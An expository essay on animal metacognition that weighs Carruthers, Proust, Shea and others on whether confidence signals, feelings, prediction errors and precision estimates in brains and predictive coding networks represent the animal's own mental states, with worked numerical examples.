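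They find similar behaviour in creatures that few researchers would credit with metacognition. Pigeons will give up part of a reward to learn a few seconds early whether a reward is coming, although the information doesn't change their chances of getting it. Ten-month-old babies who have seen an object apparently pass through a wall will later bang it on a surface, as if to find out whether it is solid. If pigeons and babies do this without thinking about their own ignorance, monkeys might too.

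Great apes may sometimes work out that they are uncertain because they lack a particular piece of information, and then find a way to get it, according to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. But a questioning attitude would also direct a search at the missing fact, so targeted search alone isn't enough to distinguish a first-order explanation from a metacognitive one. Carruthers and Williams propose testing this by having people search for information while either judging their own confidence or doing another, equally difficult task. If search requires metacognition, the confidence judgements should interfere with it more than the other task does, but they predict no difference.

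The trigger is the least secure part of this account. The bird starts foraging because its memory search failed, so something in the bird must respond to the failure. Carruthers and Williams held in 2019 that questioning attitudes are sensitive to ignorance without representing it.

### From attention to precision

All these versions rely on the principle that one process can monitor or control another without representing it. Carruthers and Williams's two examples were attention, which controls perception, and the saliency system, the part of attention that monitors unattended percepts and memories for anything relevant.

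The argument extends to precision weighting, although this is an inference. If the brain attends to a signal by raising its expected precision, and attention is not metacognition, then raising expected precision is not metacognition either. The Doberman example suggests that attention involves more than expected reliability, but the conclusion doesn't depend on equating attention with precision, because changing the gain on an error is still a form of control, and control does not imply representation.

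But counterexamples of this kind show only that a controlling process need not represent what it controls. A particular one still might. A precision estimate is more than a gain because, unlike the position of a volume knob, it can be accurate or inaccurate. If it implies an average squared error of 4 and the true average is 9, it is wrong. So it represents something, but the argument from attention does not establish what.

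In the opt-out example, the noise in the monkey's percept has so far had a fixed variance of 1. Suppose the screen dims and the variance rises to 4, so the precision falls from 1 to 0.25. The monkey's belief that the box is dense should now have a strength of Φ(*x*/2), and it should opt out whenever *x* is within about 0.51 of zero. If it kept using the old precision, it would opt out on only 10% of the trials at the boundary, instead of 20%. An animal that copes with dim screens therefore needs something like a precision estimate, which helps set the strength of a first-order belief.

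The estimate could be about the world or about the monkey's own percepts. On the first reading, it concerns the range of boxes that tend to go with a given percept when the screen is dim, and it is no more about the monkey's mind than a belief that distant objects are hard to make out. But some visual noise comes from the eye and brain rather than the light, and an estimate of how inaccurate percepts tend to be would be about percepts, which are representations. Carruthers and Williams can't dismiss this second reading by saying that the monkey has no concept of a percept, because they allow that a state can represent one's own cognition without concepts.

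The comparison with saliency is weaker still. The saliency system responds to what a percept represents, so it treats a snake differently from a stick. A network's rule for learning precision uses only the size of the errors, so an error of 2 has the same effect whether the network misjudged the size of a snake or of a stick. The reason for calling saliency monitoring first-order was that it responds to the contents of percepts, and that reason doesn't carry over to precision estimates. This doesn't prove that the estimates are about the errors, because the size of the errors normally depends on the world too. Carruthers and the philosopher Nicholas Shea disagree on the separate question of whether an error signal itself represents the prediction it corrects.

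### Model-free metacognition

In 2022 Carruthers and Williams moved somewhat closer to their opponents' view. They distinguished two forms of metacognition. The model-based form involves at least a simple model of one's own mind, as when people judge that they have a poor memory for names. The model-free form represents a mental state or process without such a model. They still found no good evidence that animals have the model-based form, but they accepted two examples of the model-free form.

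The first is a signal with the content *unknown*. They now hold that curiosity, interest and failed memory searches involve such signals, whereas in 2019 they said that curiosity was sensitive to ignorance without representing it. A signal with this content is about what the bird knows, because the food is unknown *to the bird*, and being unknown is not a feature of the food or of the log it lies under.

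The second is a signal of mental effort, which rises and falls with the animal's use of its executive resources. The animal appraises this signal when it decides whether to concentrate harder or give up. This complicates the argument from attention, because on the 2022 view a decision about how much attention to use depends on a representation of something mental, even if attention itself need not represent the percepts it strengthens.

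A precision estimate has little in common with the first of these signals. A network can have a very good estimate of how unreliable a signal is, and the signal's reliability is then known. The precision of the network's own current estimate is more similar to the first signal. As that precision approaches zero, every possible value becomes about equally likely, which is one way to describe not knowing. But even a wide range of possibilities is about the world. "The food is within a hundred metres of the tree" is vaguer than "the food is within one metre of the tree", but both are about food. A network could represent the vaguer claim without any further signal that the location is unknown.

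The effort signal is a closer match. Like a precision estimate, it is a magnitude that helps to regulate the process it depends on, and it requires no model of the mind. One difference is that the animal appraises its effort and makes a decision, whereas a precision estimate may only scale an error. Another is that a precision estimate has a more obvious rival subject, the noise in the world. The effort signal could also be about something else, how hard the task is, but effort and difficulty don't always change together. An animal that has given up on a hard task is using few resources, so if the signal falls at that point, it is tracking effort rather than difficulty.

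The same test applies to precision, because bad predictions can produce large errors even when the world is not noisy. In the earlier case of a constant signal that a network always predicts wrongly, the precision estimate tracks the network's errors rather than the noise, so it seems to belong in the same category as the effort signal.

A defender of the first-order reading can reply that the estimate is mistaken in this case. A thermometer in direct sunlight overstates the air temperature, but we still take it to be measuring air temperature. The estimate's function supports this reply. Low precision is useful when errors come from noise, because the network should then mostly ignore them. When errors come from a bad prediction, low precision slows its correction. This case therefore favours noise as the content if a state's content is whatever it is useful for the state to track, but favours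 the network's own errors if content depends on what the state actually tracks.

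## Procedural metacognition: monitoring without metarepresentation

Carruthers and Williams came to accept that an animal can register something about its own mind without a model of it. Joëlle Proust uses a similar idea as her main explanation of the animal experiments. She agrees that a monkey has no concept of knowledge or memory, and that the feelings behind its choices don't metarepresent anything. But she thinks a monkey that opts out of a hard trial is responding to how well its own perceiving or remembering is going, so its choice doesn't depend only on states about pixels, keys and food.

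### Control and monitoring of cognitive activity

Psychologists often define metacognition as "knowing what one knows". Proust objects that this excludes, by definition, any animal that lacks the concept of knowledge. She prefers a functional definition from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, in which metacognition is a set of abilities for controlling and monitoring one's own cognitive activity. A cognitive activity is one that aims at information, such as remembering where food is or telling two tones apart.

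In a 2016 blog post, *How does metacognition work?*, Proust uses two examples from vision to show what this definition includes and excludes. Someone who squints at a distant sign is trying to get more information, so squinting expresses metacognitive monitoring. The pupil's reflex in bright light also involves monitoring and control, but its function is to protect the eye, so it is not metacognitive.

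Proust distinguishes conceptual from procedural metacognition. Conceptual metacognition consists of judgements that draw on beliefs, such as "I'm bad at remembering names", about oneself and the task. Procedural metacognition monitors and controls cognitive activity without representing mental states as mental states. Human adults have both forms, but she thinks monkeys, rats and very young children can have the procedural form alone.

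### Cues from the way processing runs

Proust draws on the work of the psychologist Asher Koriat to explain how something could monitor a memory search without representing memories. Koriat studied the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer before it has come to mind. He found that wrong fragments of an answer can produce this feeling as strongly as correct ones, which suggests that it depends on how the search runs and not, as early theories held, on detecting the answer in memory. The cues include how soon something comes to mind, how long the whole process takes and how many competing answers it activates. Psychologists call the general ease of processing "fluency".

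Suppose someone tries to recall the capital of Australia. If "Canberra" comes to mind at once and alone, the person will feel confident. If "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Canberra" come slowly and compete, the person will feel unsure. A mechanism could measure the delay and the competition without any access to what the names mean, and this would be useful if answers that came quickly and without competition were usually more accurate.

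Proust's book *The Philosophy of Metacognition* proposes a mechanism with two accumulators. Langland-Hassan explains in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that the first gathers evidence for each answer and chooses between them, while the second adjusts how much evidence a choice requires, based on past successes and failures. According to Kourken Michaelian's 2015 review of Proust's book, this mechanism lets the animal compare its actual confidence in a task with the confidence it expected to have.

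The animal is not aware of these cues, but they produce a conscious metacognitive feeling that guides its choices flexibly. Koriat calls this the "cross-over principle". Proust, in *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, describes feelings as the outputs of comparators, mechanisms that compare an observed value with an expected one. Each feeling has an intensity, a valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and a tendency to act. A pleasant feeling during a memory search encourages the person to continue, and an unpleasant one encourages them to give up. Some comparators produce no feeling, such as those that correct an expert typist's errors before the typist notices them.

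These feelings can resist correction. Proust cites an experiment by Ravit Nussinson and Koriat in which people rated how hard some anagrams would be for others. Anagrams that came with their solutions seemed easier, and this biased the ratings. People corrected their ratings once they learned about the bias, but the bias returned when they later made similar judgements under time pressure. This suggests that the feeling comes from a mechanism that beliefs don't affect, at least in people.

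A feeling of this kind avoids metarepresentation on Proust's narrow definition, because fluency is a feature of the processing and not of the content. But a state that represented a memory search as slow would count as metarepresentation on the wider definition that Carruthers and Williams use, because it would be about the animal's own cognition, even if it did not represent what the animal was trying to remember.

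Proust's second defence is that feelings don't refer to anything. They "express" an affordance, an opportunity such as the chance of retrieving a name, and because they involve no concepts, they cannot misrepresent it. This is harder to accept, because Proust also distinguishes feelings based on valid cues from those that are not, and holds that animals learn to match their confidence to their success. If someone has a strong feeling of knowing and then fails to remember, the feeling seems to have been inaccurate, much as a precision estimate can be.

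### Three things an animal has to learn

Feelings are useful only if they predict success. Proust describes three steps by which an animal learns to use them:

1. **Calibration.** The animal learns how likely it is to succeed at a type of task overall.
2. **Resolution.** It learns to adjust its confidence on each trial to its likely performance on that trial.
3. **A decision criterion.** It learns how confident it must be for answering to be worthwhile, given the rewards and penalties.

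Suppose two monkeys each get 70 out of 100 trials right. The first is 70% confident on every trial, so it is well calibrated but has no resolution. The second is 90% confident on 50 trials, of which it gets 45 right, and 50% confident on the other 50, of which it gets 25 right. It is equally well calibrated, but it also has resolution, because it is more confident on the trials it is more likely to get right.

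In the earlier opt-out example, a reward was worth 10, a time-out −5 and moving on 4, so an animal should decline when its chance of being right is below 60%. Over 100 trials, the first monkey answers everything and earns 70 × 10 − 30 × 5 = 550. The second declines the 50 trials it is unsure about and earns 45 × 10 − 5 × 5 + 50 × 4 = 625. If the time-out were worth −1 instead, the criterion would fall to about 45% and the second monkey should answer every trial, even though its confidence would be the same. Similarly, Koriat and others found that changing the pay-offs changed which memory questions people chose to answer, but not which ones they were more confident about.

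Proust argues that rewards for responding to particular stimuli contribute only to the third step, and only partly. Calibration and resolution also need internal feedback, which comes from the cognitive activity itself. She cites a model in which the brain computes a confidence prediction error, the difference between its current confidence and the confidence it has learned to expect. If a monkey expects a confidence of 0.7 and smooth processing raises its confidence to 0.9, the error is +0.2. This error can train the animal as an unexpected reward would, even without food. As evidence, she cites experiments in which the confidence of infants, rats and monkeys seems to depend on more than expected reward.

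Internal feedback alone cannot calibrate an animal's confidence, though. If a monkey were always 90% confident but right only half the time, its confidence would always match what it expected, so it would have no error to learn from. Proust's account avoids this problem because the learned standard also depends on past successes and failures. The animal therefore needs some evidence of whether it was right, and in most experiments that evidence is the reward.

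### The objection that metacognition would be everywhere

Carruthers objects that if monitoring of this kind counts as metacognition, far too much will count. When someone reaches for a cup, the motor system predicts where the hand will be, compares this with where it is and corrects the difference. The brain also monitors the senses when it combines them, since it gives more weight to whichever is currently more reliable. Calling all this metacognitive, he says, "completely trivializes the notion", and finding metacognition in a monkey would then tell us very little.

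Proust replies that metacognition belongs to the whole agent, concerns decisions about cognitive activities, and works through conscious feelings that the agent can follow or ignore. Motor control usually does not qualify because it does not concern cognitive activities. An animal at the edge of a stream needs to know whether it can jump, not whether it has enough information to jump. The weighting of the senses does not qualify because it is automatic and subpersonal, meaning that parts of the brain do it without any decision by the animal. It is also fast and uses few resources, whereas metacognition uses more and tends to occur when something goes wrong.

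The senses matter most here because the brain combines their estimates by precision weighting. Suppose sight gives an object's width as 50 millimetres with a precision of 3, and touch gives 54 with a precision of 1. The best estimate is (3 × 50 + 1 × 54) / 4 = 51. If the room darkens and the precision of sight falls to 1/3, the best estimate moves to 53. People's judgements come close to these estimates, and people don't have to decide to rely more on touch.

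Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, agrees that combining the senses in this way is not metacognition, but gives a more mechanical reason. When an image is noisy, a wider spread of neurons responds to it, and this spread weakens the influence of vision on the combined estimate, so no separate mechanism has to measure the noise. People may feel that seeing has become harder, but this feeling doesn't cause the shift towards touch. Combining the senses therefore doesn't meet a condition for metacognition from Proust's own book, that one subsystem must evaluate or represent another.

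That test and the 2019 reply could give different results for a predictive coding network. In the circuit theory of Granier and colleagues, separate synapses and cells compute precision. One could describe them as a subsystem that evaluates another, so the network might pass the book's test, although this is an inference. It would fail the conditions in the 2019 reply because it makes no decision as a whole agent and has no known feelings.

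Consciousness is the most questionable of those conditions. The psychologist Lynn Reder argued against Koriat that metacognition can work through unconscious feelings, citing people with blindsight, who respond to things they report not seeing. In *How does metacognition work?*, Proust acknowledges this dispute and says that unconscious mechanisms also help to control cognitive actions. She suggests that conscious feelings provide a "common currency" in which an animal can weigh its uncertainty against food, effort and danger. If that is their purpose, the signal matters because it can affect the animal's choices, and it is an open question whether it must be conscious to do so.

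### What ordinary precision weighting lacks

Ordinary precision weighting is not procedural metacognition under Proust's 2019 criterion. Proust applies the criterion to the weighting of the senses, not to artificial networks, but the operation is the same. A precision estimate scales an error, and the network cannot disregard the estimate or sample the input again because of it.

Unlike the pupil's reflex, precision weighting has an informational goal, because its function is to produce better estimates. So it is excluded from procedural metacognition only by the requirement of a whole agent that makes decisions and has feelings. That requirement concerns how a system uses a signal, so it doesn't determine whether a precision estimate represents noise in the world or the network's own errors.

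A novelist who commented on Proust's blog post raised the same problem about darkness. The experience of darkness makes people move more carefully, but the novelist asked what could show whether it concerns the quality of the light or the quality of their vision. Proust replied that neuroscience should be able to find out, because a brain needs some way to distinguish when it should recalibrate its confidence from when the world has changed. A network with only one precision estimate cannot distinguish these cases, because noise and bad predictions both lower the estimate.

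The table lists what a network would need to meet Proust's conditions. Her account is about animals, so applying it to networks is an inference.

| Condition | Ordinary precision weighting | What a network would need |
|---|---|---|
| An informational goal | Present | Nothing more |
| Cues from how processing runs | Only the size of errors | A measure of settling time or of competing answers |
| A learned standard of success | Only an expected squared error | An expected success rate for each type of task |
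| A decision by the whole agent | Absent | A choice between answering, continuing and seeking more input |
| A conscious feeling | None known | Unknown |

Engineers could meet all of these conditions except perhaps the last. Many predictive coding networks take dozens of steps to settle on an estimate, so a second component could count the steps. If a network usually settled in 40 steps when it was right, and an image took 120, the component could trigger a request for another image. The single-sweep network of Baskakovs and colleagues would lack this cue. If Proust's theory requires conscious feelings, whether an artificial network could have procedural metacognition depends on whether it could be conscious. If the theory requires only a signal that does the same job, a fairly simple network could have procedural metacognition.

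Langland-Hassan points out that Proust's two-accumulator model is computational, so it should work in materials other than neurons. He takes this as a problem for her claim that feelings represent neural properties and not the content of the states they evaluate. But feelings could instead represent the number of steps a process takes, which is neither a neural property nor part of what the process represents. A network could monitor its settling time just as a brain could.

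### Feelings as predictions about error

Proust's comparators resemble the error units of predictive coding. She has proposed that a feeling is positive when a discrepancy shrinks faster than expected and negative when it shrinks more slowly. In a commentary published with Proust's article on feelings, Iuliia Pliushch suggested developing this idea within predictive coding.

In *Metacognitive Feelings*, Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) treat the valence of a feeling as the rate at which the brain expects its prediction error to fall, so a feeling is pleasant when the brain expects error to fall and unpleasant when it expects error to grow. They illustrate this with the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped." Most readers find it confusing because their attempt to parse it suddenly produces errors. The hint "parachute" removes most of those errors at once, and the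 confusion gives way to a pleasant feeling of understanding.

Expected precision affects how quickly error should fall. In the earlier example of an estimate of 10 and a signal of 14, a gain of 3/4 reduces the error from 4 to 1 in one update, but a gain of 1/4 reduces it only to 3. A network that predicts a precise signal should therefore predict that its error will fall quickly. But on this account a precision estimate only contributes to a feeling and isn't itself a feeling, because precision and the speed at which error falls are different quantities. If the estimate is already 14, there is no error left to reduce, however precise the signal is.

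Fernández Velasco and Loev use the rate to explain how a feeling of knowing develops. A person asked for the capital of Nepal may expect to retrieve it soon, which feels good and encourages them to keep searching. If the search keeps failing, the expected rate drops and the feeling fades, perhaps into the frustration of having a word on the tip of the tongue. The feeling also fades if "Kathmandu" comes to mind, because no further reduction is expected.

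They add that the brain uses bodily signals as cues to these rates. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to judge a face as familiar if it appeared while their heart was contracting rather than relaxed. This supports the claim that bodily signals influence such feelings, but it doesn't show that the brain uses these signals to predict error.

Most of the other evidence is similarly indirect. Many findings predate the account or have other explanations, and Fernández Velasco and Loev acknowledge the worry that predictive processing is flexible enough to model almost anything. They do offer some tests. A feeling's strength should follow changes in performance more closely than the absolute level of performance, and drugs that block dopamine should weaken the link between feelings of knowing and actual recall. They say a study would seriously challenge the account if it modelled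 expected rates and found that they didn't predict the valence or intensity of metacognitive feelings.

The account also makes it harder to deny that such feelings metarepresent. Fernández Velasco and Loev hold that all feelings concern predictions, and that metacognitive feelings belong to a domain in which the cognitive system predicts itself. They describe a metacognitive feeling as a model of a cognitive process, such as the search for a name. If a model represents what it models, the feeling represents something about the person's own cognition, which would make it a metarepresentation in Carruthers and Williams's wide sense but not in Proust's narrow one. A precision estimate inside the network would not have this content just because it helped produce the feeling.

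### What makes it metacognition

Nagel and Langland-Hassan doubt that Proust has identified a form of metacognition that people share with animals. Nagel says that how broadly we use the word "metacognition" is partly arbitrary, so her main objection is that feelings guide behaviour only when people take them to be about their own mental states.

Nagel cites an experiment in which Norbert Schwarz and others asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who listed twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding so many examples had felt hard. When people were told that background music would interfere with their memory, the effect disappeared, because they no longer treated the difficulty as informative. In another experiment, people who normally judged easy-to-read statements to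 be true learned after brief training to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Nagel concludes that what people infer from fluency depends on beliefs they have acquired about it.

Proust interprets such results as showing that people still have the same feeling but learn to stop relying on it, either from instructions or from a change in what the feeling predicts. Only learning from instructions clearly requires concepts. Nagel's own comparison supports Proust on this point. Nagel says that fluency comes to signify truth as the sound of a can opener comes to signify food to a cat. The cat doesn't need a theory of can openers, so an animal might learn what fluency predicts without a theory of its own mind. But the comparison also raises a problem for Proust, because it makes fluency look like any other learned cue, except that it comes from inside.

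Langland-Hassan says that if an animal can metacognise without representing its own mental states, it is not very clear what "metacognition" means. He develops a challenge from Josef Perner, who suggests that an animal might just judge a trial to be difficult. That judgement depends on the animal's abilities, but judging that a room is hot also depends on the person judging, and nobody calls that metacognitive. Proust's examples of what feelings express, such as "this is difficult", fit Perner's reading well. Even her second accumulator could be setting the level of difficulty at which it is worth answering, rather than the level of confidence.

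Langland-Hassan suggests that Proust could accept this and still defend the importance of the animal experiments. People may learn a rule such as "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". A first-order judgement of difficulty would then be one component of recognising one's own ignorance, and the experiments would show that animals have that component.

The suggestion extends to precision, though this is again an inference. Someone who registers that a scene is too dark to see clearly can conclude that their eyesight is unreliable there. A precision estimate could supply the premise that the scene is too dark and still be entirely about the scene.

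## The argument that error and reliability signals represent other representations

Carruthers and Proust disagree about what animals monitor, but both explain the opt-out experiments without appealing to what they would call metarepresentation. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that some ordinary brain signals are metarepresentations. On his view, metarepresentation requires neither concepts nor a theory of mind, and it may occur in almost any animal that learns from rewards.

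*Apes have culture but may not know that they do* distinguishes representing a representation from representing it *as* a representation, which a child can do if they understand that someone else has a false belief. Shea's claim that error and reliability signals represent other representations requires only the first. Greely (2023), in *Nonconceptual Metacognition*, reaches a similar position by considering how animals tell perceptions apart from memories. Greely argues that rats and mice do this by representing their own states, and that these representations must be nonconceptual because the animals have no concepts of mental states. Greely thinks the evidence is against the explanation a sceptic could offer, that the brain just keeps perception and memory in separate channels.

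### Reward prediction errors

Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, starts from a simple model of how animals learn what their actions are worth. The animal stores an expectation *V* of the average reward for an action. When the action brings a reward *r*, the animal computes the reward prediction error,

δ = *r* − *V*,

and changes the expectation to *V* + αδ, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a monkey expects 6 drops of juice for pressing a lever and gets 10. The error is 4, and with a learning rate of 0.25 the expectation rises to 7.

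Neuroscientists have found a signal like this in the brain. Wolfram Schultz and others recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of juice about a second after a light or sound. The neurons fired more after the cue but did not respond to the juice that followed. They also fired more when juice came without a cue, and if no juice followed a cue, they fired less when it was due. They were therefore responding to the difference between the juice and what the monkey expected, not to the juice itself. According to *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a post on the blog Common Currencies that summarizes Shea's paper, Shea notes that such signals occur in humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps even insects.

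To decide what the signal is about, Shea uses a stricter test than the definition of metarepresentation used so far. A state passes only if the *content* of another representation figures in its correctness condition, the condition under which it is accurate. The blog gives the example of a price tag. A remark that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag fails the test because it is about a representation but not its content, while a remark that the price on the tag is lower than last week passes because it is also about the content.

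Reward prediction errors seem to represent other representations. An error signal of 4 is accurate only if the reward exceeded the stored expectation by 4 drops, so its accuracy depends partly on what the expectation represents. Shea adds that the signal also has an imperative content, which is to raise the expectation in proportion to the error. A monkey doesn't need a concept of an expectation for the signal to have either content.

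### Could the signal be about the reward alone?

Shea also considers how someone might replace such a reading with a first-order one, and discusses Proust and Carruthers on metacognitive feelings in that connection. Carruthers thinks the bad feeling on a hard trial is about pressing the key, not about the animal's doubt. By the same reasoning, a reward prediction error could be about the juice rather than the expectation.

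On the simplest version, the signal means "this was 4 drops more than average". Suppose that the lever has always delivered 10 drops on average, and the monkey's expectation of 6 is wrong. A reward of 10 is then average, so on this reading a signal of 4 is false. The signal still does what it should, because it moves the expectation towards 10. Its usefulness depends on how far the reward is from the expectation, not from the true average.

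A better first-order reading is that the signal means "this was 4 drops more than 6". Here the expectation supplies the number 6, but the signal is not about the expectation. However, the same signal occurs when the monkey expects 16 drops and gets 20, and the learning mechanism treats the two cases alike by adding 1 to whatever it has stored. The two cases have in common an expectation that was 4 drops too low. A defender of the first-order reading could answer that the signal means "4 more than *that* amount", and that the occasion determines which amount. This is coherent, but the amount is always the one that the expectation represents, and the signal always revises the expectation. Shea's reading therefore seems more natural, although the first-order reading is still possible.

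Proust's account suggests a different reason to doubt the claim. In *How does metacognition work?*, she says that the brain can predict success from the onset, intensity and coherence of neural activity, without inspecting any mental content. A signal about these features would fail Shea's test, as the remark about the printer does. Neurons that compute a reward prediction error also respond only to firing rates, but those rates encode the expected amount of juice, whereas the speed of a memory search does not encode the name someone is trying to remember.

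Carruthers has criticised Shea's proposals. He accepts that animals have model-free metacognition, but he thinks the most plausible examples are appraisals of mental effort. He holds in other work that control does not require representation, and one could infer from this an objection to the argument about error signals. A spring pulls a door harder the further the door is from its frame, but does not represent the distance. An error signal might adjust an expectation in the same way.

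The comparison with a spring leaves out the possibility of error. Suppose a drug makes the dopamine neurons fire when the reward is exactly as large as the monkey expected. The monkey would then expect a larger reward, and its later predictions would be less accurate. It is natural to call the signal false and to say that this is why the predictions got worse. Carruthers could reply that the neurons have merely malfunctioned, as a spring does when it rusts. To decide between these descriptions, we need a theory of when a malfunction counts as a misrepresentation.

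### Senders, receivers and functions

One such theory is teleosemantics, on which a signal's content depends on the functions of the devices that produce and use it. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann 2024) uses it to extend Shea's conclusion from reward prediction errors to all prediction errors. The theory describes a sender, a receiver and a signal between them. The sender and receiver share a function, an effect they have been preserved for producing by natural selection, learning or design. The receiver's success depends on some state that it cannot observe, so it does better by responding to the signal. If we can explain this improvement only by a relation between the signal and the state, the signal represents the state. The signal also has directive content, which is the effect it is supposed to bring about.

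Functions matter here because a signal correlates with too many things. An error of 4 correlates with both large rewards and low expectations, and a theory that relied on correlation alone could not easily determine which one it represents. Sebastián and Artiga argue more generally, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, that purely informational theories of content cannot account for metarepresentation. Shea's own later theory also relies on functions. In the definitions that Egan quotes, a function can come from evolution, learning or intentional design, so parts of an artificial network can have functions too.

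Pain and Mann treat the lower level of a predictive hierarchy as the sender of a prediction error and the level above it as the receiver. The receiver's function is to reduce prediction error over the long term, which makes it more accurate about the world. It revises its estimates in response to each error, and its later predictions improve because the error matched how wrong the last prediction was. So the error represents how inaccurate the prediction was, and its directive content is to revise the estimate or act to change the world.

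Shea's case differs from Pain and Mann's in two respects. First, dopamine signals have been discovered in the brain, whereas Pain and Mann do not regard it as settled that the brain contains predictive hierarchies, so their claim about the brain is conditional. Artificial predictive coding networks certainly have prediction errors, because their designers put them there. Second, Shea's model stores a single number for each action, while a level in a predictive hierarchy contains a model of causes and probabilities. Pain and Mann hold that the error is about the particular prediction, not the model that produced it.

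Pain and Mann also answer a worry about circularity. If error signals keep a model accurate, these metarepresentations seem to come before the first-order representations they are about. Pain and Mann reply that what gives a model its content is different from what keeps it accurate. The model represents the world because its structure resembles the structure of causes in the world, as a map resembles a town. Complaints from travellers may improve the map, but it already represented the town before anyone complained.

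One of Pain and Mann's examples fits their account less well. A person wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes on a chair for a sinister figure. Pain and Mann assign the content "there is a sinister figure" to both the predictions and the prediction errors. That content is about the room, so it is first-order. Their general account seems more convincing than this application of it, because a higher level uses an error to determine how far to revise its prediction, and would do so whatever was on the chair.

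### What a precision estimate is about

Pain and Mann's argument concerns predictions and errors, so extending it to precision is an inference. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to treating precision directly. Its example is a group of neurons in the visual cortex whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The variance of firing across the group shows how closely the neurons agree, so it carries information about the reliability of the percept. Carrying information only requires a correlation, so the brain may not use it. But if the brain uses the variance to control how much influence the percept has, Shea, Boldt and colleagues count the variance as a metacognitive representation.

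This is weighting by reliability, so Shea and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Nagel and Proust about combining the senses. Unlike Proust, they hold that automatic, unconscious processes can be metacognitive and that many animals have such processes. Their disagreement with Nagel is partly factual, because nothing measures the noise in the case he describes. A predictive coding network that learns precision has a separate quantity for reliability, so it is a better example for Shea and colleagues than Nagel's.

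A separate quantity might still be about the world. Neuroscientists describe precision in at least three ways:

- **Noise in the world.** *Predictive Coding* relates precision at the lowest level to the variance of the data, which comes partly from nature and partly from noise in the senses.
- **The reliability of a signal.** *The dysconnection hypothesis* (2016) compares the brain to a listener who adjusts the volume of competing channels, and *Toward the unity of pathological and exertional fatigue* contrasts predictions of sensory input with "second-order predictions" of its reliability.
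- **The expected inaccuracy of a prediction.** *Repetition suppression and its contextual determinants in predictive coding* holds that precision must itself minimise surprise about the size of prediction errors.

These descriptions come from explanations of how the brain works, not from arguments about content, and writers switch between them easily. *Consciousness in active inference* describes precision as a prediction of how reliable one's own beliefs are, and soon afterwards as how reliably observations correspond to their hidden causes. The beliefs are representations, but the hidden causes need not be.

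The three quantities usually rise and fall together. The table gives three cases in which a network has an average squared error of 4, each for a different reason.

| Cause of the errors | Noise in the world | Noise in the incoming signal | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object flickers around a steady average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The object is steady but the eye is noisy | 0 | 4 | 4 |
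| Nothing is noisy but each prediction is 2 too low | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The learned precision would be 0.25 in every case, so the estimate tracks the expected inaccuracy of the prediction. *Predictive coding, precision and natural gradients* (2021) reports a related experiment that separates the sources. The input had a variance of 2, and in one condition noise also affected the prediction. A network that weighted its errors by precision learned a variance of about 2 when only the input was noisy, and about 4 when both were.

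But on a teleosemantic theory, what a precision estimate represents depends on which relation explains the receiver's success, and a low estimate helps the receiver only when the errors come from noise. Fernández Velasco and Loev give the example of a foggy road at night, where an error is more likely to come from noise than from a wrong prediction. A low estimate is equally useful whether the noise comes from the world or from the eye, so on this theory the best candidate for what it represents is the reliability of the signal.

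Whether a precision estimate is a metarepresentation depends on the signal whose reliability it estimates. At the bottom of the hierarchy, that signal is the activity of sensory cells, and philosophers could reasonably disagree about whether this activity already represents anything. At higher levels, the signal comes from a level that has its own estimates of the world. A precision estimate there represents how reliable those estimates are, so it is about representations. It also passes Shea's stricter test if "reliable" means close to the truth and not merely steady, because closeness to the truth depends on content.

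On Pain and Mann's theory, the answer could also differ between networks. A model gets its content by resembling the world, and only the signals between models get theirs from their functions. Baskakovs and colleagues observe that networks that learn precision usually treat it as a slowly changing parameter rather than a belief revised from moment to moment. A variance stored in a synapse is part of the model, so it could represent how variable things are by resemblance, as the width of a road on a map represents the width of the real road. *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits* instead proposes that one area computes a precision from its current activity and sends it to another. That precision is a signal with a receiver, which makes it a better candidate for metarepresentation.

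### Estimates of one's own noise

Some neuroscientists simply classify such estimates as higher-order. In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Megan Peters and Hojjat Azimi Asrari do so on the ground that the estimates are about the noise in first-order representations. They propose that the brain estimates this noise in the same way that it estimates things in the world, by combining present evidence with past experience:

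*p*(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ *p*(estimate | uncertainty) × *p*(uncertainty).

The formula has three parts, and on this account each is a kind of higher-order representation. A "likelihood-like" representation estimates how noisy a percept is now. A "prior-like" one encodes expectations about how noisy such percepts usually are. A "posterior-like" one combines the two, and reports of confidence draw on the result. A weighted average roughly illustrates how this works. Suppose a person expects their vision at dusk to have a noise variance of 2, and this expectation has the weight of ten observations. If five new observations suggest a variance of 5, the combined estimate is (10 × 2 + 5 × 5) / 15 = 3.

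Precision estimates resemble the prior-like kind when they reflect expectations, as in the attention account. In *Sensory Precision Inference for Multimodal Arbitration under Uncertainty* (2026), an artificial network learned to rely on different senses for different categories of object, and these expectations influenced its choices when the senses were noisy or in conflict. The data were synthetic, so the expectations reflect artificial statistics. It is also hard to tell what such an expectation is about. A network that relied more on hearing for bells than for cushions could be representing something about its hearing, or just that bells are loud.

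Peters and Azimi Asrari distinguish being in an uncertain state from representing the uncertainty. Other researchers have used activity in the visual cortex to estimate how uncertain a person's percept of a tilted pattern is. They found that people's choices vary more when this uncertainty is high, and concluded that people monitor it. Peters and Azimi Asrari object that the finding shows only that uncertainty affects choices. A blurred percept would make choices more variable even if nothing in the brain measured the blur.

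Evidence of a separate estimate has to come from cases where the estimate and the actual uncertainty differ. Peters and Azimi Asrari cite work by Winter and Peters on central and peripheral vision, in which wrong expectations about noise could explain why people's confidence did not match their accuracy. Peters and Azimi Asrari also trained a type of AI model that denoises images on brain scans of people who were learning to control their own brain activity. The noise distributions it learned captured some of the differences in how well people did the task. They take this as a sign that the brain learns expectations about its own noise, but the support is indirect, because a model can fit people's performance without working as their brains do.

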